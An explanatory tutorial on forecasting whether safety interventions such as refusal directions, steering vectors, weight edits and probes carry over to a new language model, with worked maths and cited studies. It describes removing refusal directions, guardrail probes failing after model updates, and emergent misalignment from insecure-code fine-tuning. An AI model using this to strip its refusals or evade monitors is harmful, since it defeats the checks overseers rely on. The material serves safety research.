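# Predicting whether a safety intervention will carry over to a new model

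## Safety interventions and the problem of a new model

A safety intervention is a change to a trained language model to make it behave more safely, for instance by refusing more requests for help with a crime. The intervention can alter the numbers inside the model while it runs, edit its stored weights, or train it further. Developers build and validate an intervention on one model, and a successor often arrives within months. Predicting whether the intervention will carry over means estimating whether it will work on the new model before anyone tries it there, using measurements of both models that take little compute.

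Suppose a team runs a chat assistant built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The assistant refuses most dangerous requests, but not all. The team finds a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals, and strengthens refusal by adding some of that pattern when a conversation looks risky. Testing this takes longer than building it, because the team has to check that the assistant still answers harmless questions, such as those about kitchen knives. Then the developer releases a new version of the model. The team wants to know whether the pattern it found in the old model (the *source model*) is still useful in the new one (the *target model*). Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ask more generally whether researchers can reuse what they extracted from existing models or must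 analyse each new one from scratch.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, its *activations*: hundreds of numbers in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one. The list begins as a stored vector for the token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ updates it in two steps:

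$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token.

A *direction* is a vector in the space of these activations that researchers have associated with some behaviour. The one in the running example comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, recorded the residual stream just after each instruction, averaged each group and subtracted. This *difference of means* is

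$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t).$$

They computed it for every layer and several token positions, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (2, 5) and (2, 7). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 6), so $r = (3, -4)$. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (2, 5) moves it to (5, 1), near the harmful ones. If the later layers respond as they would to a harmful prompt, the model refuses. Real models do refuse harmless requests when the direction is added. One Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal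 direction in each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

The same vector can also serve as a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations without changing them. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying each activation by this vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives scores of 1.6 and 1.2 for the harmful prompts and −2.8 and −4.4 for the harmless ones. Any threshold between −2.8 and 1.2 separates the two groups. Google has worked on adding probes to its production Gemini deployments, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), so whether a probe will still work after the model is replaced is a practical concern too.

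Two cautions apply to transferring a refusal direction to a new model. The first is that nothing in the transformer's design guarantees that adding a vector at one layer will have a predictable effect on later layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every later layer responds non-linearly to the changed input, so the success of such additions is an empirical finding, and the team's finding is about the source model. The second is that a model may have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, with the directions for safety refusals closer to each other than to those for refusals based on a lack of ability. A team comparing directions across two models should therefore build both from the same prompts, or it may mistake a difference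 between prompts for a difference between models.

### Three kinds of intervention

*Steering* adds a direction $r$ to a model's activations, or removes it, while the model runs. At a chosen layer, the team replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built vectors from pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, and used them to increase or decrease behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Too large a multiplier degraded the text. Producing a vector needs no training and took them under five minutes on one GPU. Switching steering off restores the original model. The team reuses the vector along with a layer and a strength.

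A *weight edit* changes the stored weights directly, usually by calculation rather than further training. A common form is the rank-one edit, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \alpha u v^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the edited matrix produces $Wx + \alpha (v^{\top}x)\,u$, which is the old output plus the vector $u$ scaled by $\alpha$ and by how well $x$ matches $v$. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into many such edits, spread over individual attention heads and MLP neurons. At equal performance on ordinary tasks, the edited models scored 17.2% better on safety than the strongest steering method in the comparison. They also run on standard software, with no extra step at each token. Reusing a weight edit on a new model means applying the same change to its weights, which requires a matrix of the same shape with roughly the same function.

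*Safety fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour or on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those preferences and then train the chat model to score well with it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with steering. It describes fine-tuning as hard to reverse, RLHF as needing a lot of human data and apt to change behaviour globally, and steering as local and easy to undo. Variants such as LoRA use fewer resources by training only a small low-rank addition to the weights. To carry a fine-tune over to a new model, developers usually repeat the training procedure with the same data. The question is then whether this will produce the same behaviour from a different starting point.

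*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote steering into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model on other material. The old behaviour could return even though the edit remained intact. Checking that an edit is still present is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour.

### Why the numbers do not line up

The team often cannot carry out the simplest plan, which is to copy $r$ into the new model. If the source's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and the target's has 4,096, $r$ cannot be added to the target's. It can also be unclear which layer to use, because layer 8 of 16 has no certain counterpart in a model with 80 layers. Researchers commonly match layers by relative depth, a convention that sometimes works badly.

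Equal sizes do not rescue the plan, because the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the argument out for a block $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Let $Q$ be a rotation, so that $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new block computes

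$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx) = Q\,F(x),$$

which is the old output, rotated. The rotation cancels before the non-linear step and returns after it, and the next block can absorb it in the same way. (Some normalisation steps need extra care, because subtracting the mean singles out one direction.) Engineers exploit this: *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so that they run well with 4-bit numbers.

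A quarter turn of the two-dimensional model sends each $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The harmful mean moves from (5, 2) to (−2, 5), and the harmless mean moves from (2, 6) to (−6, 2). The turned model's refusal direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, or (4, 3). Its inner product with the original direction, (3, −4), is 12 − 12 = 0. The two models give identical answers to every prompt, yet their refusal directions are at right angles. A team that copied the old vector into the new model would not move its activations along the new refusal direction at all.

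Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, however, reports that individual coordinates are special in trained models. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. This hardly helps the team, because two separately trained models can both have special coordinates but use them to represent different things. Researchers instead fit a *map*, a function that turns the source model's activations into the target's on the same prompts, and apply it to the direction.

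### Four kinds of new model

The difficulty of carrying an intervention over depends partly on where the new model comes from. It is lowest when the new model is another fine-tune of the same base model, or a compressed copy of it, because their layers and coordinates share an origin and the old vector can be inserted without conversion. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how far this can be trusted, using probes that were trained on two chat models and then frozen. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision cut AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA fine-tuning and 54% for fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model. The property being probed mattered as much as the type of update. Probes for private information had drops this large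 in 57% of cases, and probes for refusal in 8%. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than vanished. These results concern only reading properties from activations. A direction that has drifted too far to read well might still steer the model, though it would be rash to assume so.

A probe can fail after a model update even if it still ranks prompts as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with publicly released updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the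 ranking unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts above the threshold. The strength setting of a steering vector is also calibrated, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to carry over more reliably than a probe's threshold.

A larger model in the same family shares a developer, a design and much of the training data with its smaller siblings, but usually has a wider residual stream and more layers. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues) used learned maps to carry steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to shorten reasoning in siblings with up to 235 billion. The direction worked at every size, with its strength retuned for each. Steering itself may become less effective as models grow. *Scaling laws for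 activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built a separate refusal vector in each of the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 and fitted the peak effect as $y = 0.081 + 2.4e^{-0.42x}$, with $x$ in billions of parameters. The fitted effects are about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all of the decline falls between the two smaller models. The curve has three free constants and was fitted to only three models, so it is not a reliable basis for extrapolation.

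Knowing that two models belong to the same family can be a misleading guide to whether an intervention will carry over. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced number data that passed a cat-related trait on to students trained on it. A student from the same pretraining run showed the trait 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. Students of four other sizes in the same family changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Ordinary safety examples, whose content is in plain words, probably depend less on a shared pretraining run than number data does. A forecaster should still record both whether the new model is from the same family and whether it comes from the same pretraining run.

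A model from a different family has a different tokenizer, different training data and usually a different width, so carrying an intervention over requires some kind of map between the two models. Some families are also further apart than others. After expressing directions in shared coordinates, Kim and Han found an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated), but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. A different architecture is the hardest case and the least studied. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions from a model that fills in masked text in any order did not reliably work in an ordinary model that writes from left to right.

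### What a forecast has to deliver

A useful forecast is made before the result is known and specifies the source, the target and the intervention. It estimates how much of the effect will survive, with a level of confidence. Researchers express this as *recovery*, the share of the effect of the target's own version of the intervention that the transferred version reproduces. The forecast should also specify where and how strongly to intervene, because an intervention that can work may fail at the wrong setting. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared 11 chat models and found that Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction did nothing at a quarter or half of the model's depth, at any strength they tried. At three quarters, it made the model refuse every harmless test prompt. A team that reused the halfway setting from its old model would have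 wrongly concluded that the direction does not work.

The measurements must take little compute, which here means running prompts through the models, recording activations, and fitting at most a simple regression to the records. Training the target, or generating and grading thousands of its answers, takes too much compute to qualify. For example, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores concepts within a model using a measurement that requires no training. The score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the concepts' actual steerability across five models. The steerability analysis took about two GPU-hours per model on a single consumer graphics card.

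A forecast is useful when it saves effort over simply trying the intervention, and in the running example it saves very little. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction inside each target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts and got 97% of the full effect. Carrying it over from another model, with the same prompts added to the map's training data, gave 103%, with overlapping error intervals. A team that can read the target's activations and has two short lists of prompts can compute a new direction in minutes. Forecasts are more useful when labels are scarce, and more useful still when trying the intervention requires a full fine-tuning run or when one update puts dozens of interventions in doubt at once. Duan studied the last case and found that predictors using only information available before the update was tested beat the best simple lookup in three of four trials on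 unseen groups. Duan recommends using them to decide which probes to recheck first, and rechecking after every fine-tune regardless.

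## Deciding what counts as carrying over

To score a forecast that an intervention "will transfer", someone must first decide what result would make it true. Researchers use the word for at least three results: the old vector works unchanged on the new model, the old vector works after conversion through a map, or the old recipe works when rerun on the new model. An intervention can transfer between two models in one of these senses but not in another.

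### Copying, mapping and rebuilding

A *carried direction* is the old vector mapped into the new model. A *native direction* is rebuilt from the same labelled prompts and the new model's own activations. For the model given a quarter turn, copying the old vector fails, but mapping and rebuilding both succeed.

Some reports of steering "across models" test a method by rebuilding the steering vectors for each model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and extracted every vector separately in each model. The results are evidence about whether the method carries over, but they give a team no reason to expect a vector from Llama to work in Qwen.

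A team can judge a carried direction by comparing it with the native one. A rebuilt direction is the native one, so that comparison would always give 100%, and Raj used an absolute standard instead. On held-out data, the behaviour had to move in the intended direction by more than sampling error, and accuracy on three general benchmarks had to stay within a budget fixed beforehand. With a budget of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. A forecast that "the recipe will work" doesn't specify a budget, so it would have been wrong for most settings at one point and right for most at three or five.

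### Recovery, and when it breaks

For carried directions, Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result with no intervention. Suppose the new model refuses 60 of 100 risky test prompts unaided, 90 with its native direction and 84 with the carried one. Then $R = (84 - 60)/(90 - 60) = 0.8$. Subtracting the baseline matters. The plain ratio 84/90 would give 93%, and a vector that did nothing at all would score 67%.

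A negative $R$ means the carried direction made things worse. A value above 1 can mean that the native direction is a poor reference. When Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove refusal from Qwen2.5-72B with its native direction, the model still refused 23% of harmful prompts, and carried directions often did better.

The formula is unreliable when the native direction has little effect. If the native direction raises refusals from 60 to 62 out of 100, a carried direction scores 0.5 if it gives 61 refusals, 1.5 if it gives 63, and −0.5 if it gives 59. Each response changes the score by 0.5, and the sampling error on 60 refusals out of 100 is about five responses.

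Armstrong and colleagues used a model as a target only if its own direction had a sizeable effect. For adding refusal, the model had to refuse at least half of harmful prompts unaided, and its own direction had to raise refusal of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. Mistral-7B refuses 9% of harmful prompts, so they used it only as a source. Even with these requirements, the weakest scores clustered on Llama-3.2-1B, which has one of the smallest native effects among the models they kept. For a sentiment probe, where some native probes perform near chance, they reported the difference in accuracy instead of the ratio.

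Such rules make the scores stable, but the average then covers only the admitted targets. A mean recovery of 100% leaves out every model in which the native direction failed, and a team with a new model does not yet know whether the native direction will work there. The forecast should therefore include a separate probability that it fails. The rules should also be set before the results come in. Armstrong and colleagues added one after their main run to exclude a model whose native intervention made its answers repetitive, and they reported the results with and without that model.

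$E$ also depends on the choice of prompts. Armstrong and colleagues measure added refusal on harmless prompts, because a refusal there is easy to attribute to the vector. The team in the running example instead wants more refusals of risky prompts and no more of harmless ones. High recovery on harmless prompts shows that the vector controls refusal, which is necessary for the team's purpose but far from sufficient.

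### Choosing the strength

Every number in the formula depends on the strength at which the vector is added. Armstrong and colleagues express strength as a multiple of the typical length of the target's activations, so a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as a typical activation. They then use the target's *working strength*, the smallest of five settings at which the native direction makes the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. It ranged from 0.1 in Gemma-2-27B to 0.8 in several other models. Finding it requires running and grading the native intervention, so it can be used to score a forecast, but using it to make one would require that extra work.

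Equal length is not the same as equal disturbance, because a model may be sensitive to a push in one direction and almost indifferent to a push in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare directions at a fixed *side effect* instead. They run the model on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, with and without steering, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move:

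$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities without and with the intervention, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p_0$ and $p_T$ are identical. If a model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.02$. Sadeghi and Becker try each direction at six strengths and interpolate to find its effect when $K$ reaches a set limit.

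Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this is fairer than matching lengths. For a small push of size $c$ along $v$,

$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^{\top} F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the model's output is to a push in each direction. If $v^{\top}Fv$ is 4 for the carried direction and 1 for a random one of the same length, the random one needs twice the strength to disturb the model equally. A comparison at equal length would give the random direction too small a dose and make the carried one look special.

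Sadeghi and Becker found that steering directions carried among three models kept 44% to 93% of the native effect when the side effect was held fixed, while carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's accuracy above chance. A team should therefore not score a steering forecast on how well the carried vector detects the behaviour.

A KL budget limits changes only on the neutral text used to measure it. Sadeghi and Becker warn that interventions with equal $K$ may disrupt a particular task by different amounts, and Raj found that settings that passed on the three protected benchmarks could still damage other abilities. KL is a good way to match doses, but the team still has to test the abilities its users depend on.

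### Dose needed and largest effect

If a direction carried over to a new model recovers 40% of the effect at one strength, it might need a higher strength, or it might be unable to produce the full effect at any strength. There may be no remedy in the second case.

An invented example illustrates the ambiguity. Suppose the effect at dose $d$ is $M d^2/(d^2 + m^2)$, where $M$ is the maximum effect and $m$ is the dose that produces half of it. The native direction has $M = 80$ and $m = 4$. Carried direction A has the same maximum but needs twice the dose to reach half of it ($m = 8$). Carried direction B reaches half its maximum at the same dose as the native direction, but its maximum is 32.

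| Dose | Native | A: needs twice the dose | B: lower maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 40 | 26 |
| 16 | 75 | 64 | 30 |

At dose 4, the two carried directions each produce 40% of the native effect. By dose 16, A produces 85% and B still produces 40%.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real models. The study transfers steering between two settings of the same model, a single-turn chat and an agent loop in which the model calls tools, but the same arithmetic applies to transfer between two models. Researchers had summarised this kind of transfer with a single gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto measured the ratio across the whole range of doses and found that it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others in all five cases that could be scored. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07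 to 1.11.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly identical ratios at particular doses (1.00 and 1.04), even though the required dose had moved in opposite directions. Llama's half-effect dose rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, while Qwen's fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Llama's rise is the only one in the study, and it loses statistical significance under a stricter rule about which doses to include. Pinto recommends reporting the shift in the half-effect dose. Comparisons across models should express this shift as a ratio, because dose units differ. Gemma-3-12B's half-effect dose fell by 886 units and Qwen's by 12, yet each model needed about 62% of its chat dose in the agent.

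A dose sweep also needs a coherence check at every step, because a large measured effect may come from broken text. In one OLMo-2-7B case, the measured effect in the agent rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and vanished by dose 43. Only 23% of the outputs were still coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. The fitted curve put the half-effect dose at 37, beyond the collapse. That shift would have been the largest upward one in the study, but Pinto excluded the case.

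### Controls for specificity

A large enough push in any direction can change what a model does, so a *specificity control* repeats the test with a vector that should be irrelevant. The carried direction has to clearly outperform that vector. The choice of control affects what a team learns from the test.

Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of vector in Qwen3-14B, with 320 of each kind, all at the same KL divergence. The real direction, built to reduce sycophancy, moved their score by 4.23. None of the purely random directions, which test for general disruption, moved it as much. Random directions within the eight axes along which activations vary most are a harder test, because the model uses those axes. None of these matched the real direction either, though the top 5% moved the score by more than 3.84.

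The third control keeps the original pairs of prompts but decides by coin toss which member of each pair counts as the positive example. Four of the resulting vectors beat the real direction, but each had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it, and a quarter of all the coin-toss vectors were above 0.5. Shuffling the labels had left much of the real direction in place, so the four vectors are weak evidence against it. A team that uses this control should report these cosine similarities along with the result.

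A random control can also be too easy to beat, which can make an effect look specific to the target vector when other vectors produce it too. In the Qwen model tested in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the target vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector. Three structured vectors of the same length had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

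### Emergent misalignment in four small models

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) provides the clearest case for demanding controls. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Syed fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and measured how many of 115 responses contained code or references to insecure programming. Each original model gave 4 such responses, and the fine-tuned models gave between 43 and 76.

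For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's mean activation at the final layer from the fine-tuned model's, and used the difference as the direction of misalignment. Fine-tuning Qwen on *secure* code gave a direction that separated the two versions no better than chance, so the signal came from the content of the training data. Syed then removed each direction from its own fine-tuned model, and also mapped it into the other three models by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). As controls, Syed used vectors of equal length that were random, at right angles to the real direction, or taken from the wrong layer or model. A direction counted as specific only if every control achieved less than half the reduction that the direction did.

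| Direction from → applied to | Responses with code, of 115 | Reduction | Controls that achieved at least half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → itself | 70 → 32 | 38 | none |
| Llama → itself | 83 → 32 | 51 | none |
| Ministral → itself | 55 → 17 | 38 | none |
| Gemma → itself | 49 → 28 | 21 | random, in one draw of four |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | random, orthogonal, wrong layer or model |
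| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | random, wrong layer or model |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | random, orthogonal |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | random, orthogonal, wrong layer or model |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | random, orthogonal, wrong layer or model |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | random, orthogonal, wrong layer or model |

Judged by recovery alone, several of these transfers are excellent. The direction from Qwen removed 46 responses in Llama, compared with 51 for Llama's own direction, so $R$ is about 0.9. But random vectors did comparably well in all six mapped cases, and orthogonal ones did in five. Syed concludes that the mapped directions suppress the behaviour by disturbing the target model in general, with unpredictable effects on its other behaviour. The other six pairs changed by at most one response. Reading accuracy did not identify which pairs would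 work either. The direction carried from Ministral to Qwen separated aligned from misaligned activations with 85% accuracy but removed one response, while the one from Gemma to Qwen had 77% accuracy and removed 43.

The random-vector controls suggest that dose is part of the explanation. In Llama, random vectors matched in length to the native direction removed at most 2 responses, while those matched to the direction from Qwen removed at least 23. Because random vectors don't come from any source model, the two sets can differ only in size, apart from chance, so the mapped direction was probably applied much more strongly than the native one. Syed matched vector lengths within each comparison but did not match KL across comparisons. At a smaller dose, the random vectors might have had no effect while the mapped direction still had some, or neither might have had any.

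The behaviour may also be easy to disrupt. Subtracting the directions easily suppressed code, but adding them to the original models induced almost none. Qwen went from 4 code responses to 14, and the other three models did not change. Suppressing a fragile behaviour is weaker evidence of a specific transfer than inducing one the model was not showing. In the 110-pair study by Armstrong and colleagues, which tested whether directions could induce refusal, control directions recovered at most 1% of the native effect. Syed's result therefore shows that a large $R$ without controls can be worthless, but not that mapped directions are never specific.

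### Swapping in a vector from another example

A vector carried over to a new model can beat random controls and still have a cruder effect than its label suggests. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that fail to notice contradictions and answer "entailment" every time. They built a corrective vector in Llama-3.2-1B and mapped it into a Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map left it at 6.2%. But when they applied the vector in Llama to questions it already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector was just pushing the model to answer "contradiction". The equivalent test for a refusal direction is to apply it to harmless questions that the new model already answers well.

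Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, devised a stricter control for transfers that use a separate vector for each example. They transfer the current example's vector from one model to another, then replace it with a "donor" vector from a different example with the same answer label, rescaled to the same length, while keeping everything else fixed. If the donor works equally well, the transfer conveyed at most a general push towards an answer.

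In one case, a boy admits to his parents that he failed a mathematics test, and the receiving model has to judge whether he followed a norm against lying. The donor vector comes from a story about wiping one's shoes before entering a friend's house. The model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one by 6.375 with the vector from the boy's own story, and by 1.000 with the donor vector. The model answered correctly both times, so the swap lowered its confidence but didn't change its decision.

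Across 64 such pairs of stories, carried among a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, this margin was 1.91 higher with the current vector than with the donor (95% interval 1.37 to 2.46). Accuracy was 93.5% with the current vector, 84.9% with the donor and 85.9% with no vector. In a second group of two Qwen models and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 onto a Qwen base, a general push towards the right answer raised the margin by 1.98, but the current vector had no measurable advantage over the donor (−0.01, interval −0.45 to 0.40). On a story-completion task, the current vector did have an advantage of 0.23 in the second group, but accuracy did not improve.

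Xie and colleagues use the correct label to orient both vectors, so their method is an audit and could not run in deployment. Their results also depend on how they choose donors. A steering direction is the same for every prompt, so a team cannot swap in one from another example. The team can adapt the swap by carrying the direction for an unrelated behaviour through the same map and applying it at the same KL divergence.

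### What to record

The record should begin with whether the team copied, mapped or rebuilt the vector. The entries on the right are made up and continue the example that used 100 risky prompts.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Whether the behaviour moved the intended way, and whether reversing the vector reverses the effect | Refusals rose; with the vector reversed, they fell to 41 |
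| Size | Baseline, native and carried results as raw counts, then $R$ with an interval; no $R$ if the native direction fails the inclusion rule | 60, 90 and 84 of 100; $R$ = 0.8 (0.6 to 1.0) |
| Dose | Layer, strength, half-effect dose and largest coherent effect, for both directions | Middle layer, strength 0.4; half-effect dose 0.25 (native 0.2); maximum 86 (native 91) |
| Specificity | Results for random vectors and for an unrelated carried direction, all at equal KL | 20 random vectors: 58 to 64 refusals; unrelated direction: 62 |
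| Side effects | KL on neutral text, refusals of harmless prompts, and accuracy on tasks the model already did well | KL 0.05; harmless refusals up from 1 to 3 of 100; accuracy down 0.8 points |

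## Checking whether the behaviour can be steered in the new model at all

A carried direction approximates the target model's native one, so if the native direction does nothing, the carried one will probably do nothing either. A team can check this on the target model alone, before fitting any map. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence within single models. They added hints at a wrong answer to exam questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and steered the model towards mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. When they moved vectors between sets of questions and between kinds of hint, the effect depended on how well steering worked at all in the new setting, not on how well the vector had worked in the original one.

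### How much steerability varies between models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 word tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating. They compressed the worked examples in a prompt into a vector in two ways. The first, a *function vector*, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which they added to the residual stream at one layer. The second, a *task vector*, replaces the residual stream at one layer. They applied each vector to prompts without examples and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples.

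| Share of model and task combinations reaching | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default heads and strength | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best heads and strength | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

After a search over strengths and numbers of heads, 52% of the combinations reached 90%, up from 20%, so many apparent failures came from the settings. But about a quarter still didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy. The true share of these failures is probably higher, because the search picked the best of many settings on only 50 test words per task.

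Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' depth, width, number of heads, vocabulary size, attention type and context length, and found no pattern that explained which models respond. A model's published specifications are therefore no substitute for testing it, and success in one model family isn't either. They retested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting a model's late layers with its early ones. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 26% to 32%, did not change the scores of both Llama 3 models, and lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

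Models of similar size can differ greatly in how well they can be steered on the same task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered models to name the category a thing belongs to. In the base versions, accuracy reached 90% for Gemma-2-9B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, word tasks are a poor guide to how often steering fails on safety behaviours. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction for refusal in all 13 of their chat models, and Armstrong and colleagues found one in 10 of 11. But Nguyen and colleagues could reliably increase how often a model mentions hints in only one of three models. A forecaster should start from how often steering has worked for the particular behaviour, then adjust that estimate using the checks below.

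### The baseline rate

The simplest check is whether the target already shows the behaviour without any steering. The team runs the target on $n$ prompts that call for the behaviour and counts the $k$ responses that show it. The rate and its standard error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

With 64 prompts and a rate near 50%, the error is about 6 percentage points. If the team can pose the behaviour as a choice between two answers, it need not generate any text. It can read off the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, and the one that does not, $y^-$, and average

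$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-).$$

The reason for this check is that steering mostly amplifies what a model can already do. The clearest example is Mistral-7B, which refuses 9% of harmful prompts without steering. Armstrong and colleagues added the model's own refusal direction at three depths and five strengths, and it never refused more than 20% of harmless prompts.

A low baseline rate is a warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that steering will work. Among the other ten models, Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest baseline, 64%, yet its own direction could make it refuse every harmless prompt. Llama-3.2-1B had a baseline of 73%, but steering made it refuse at most 50% of harmless prompts. Armstrong and colleagues' 50% cutoff is also nearly untested, because any cutoff between 10% and 64% would have sorted their eleven models the same way.

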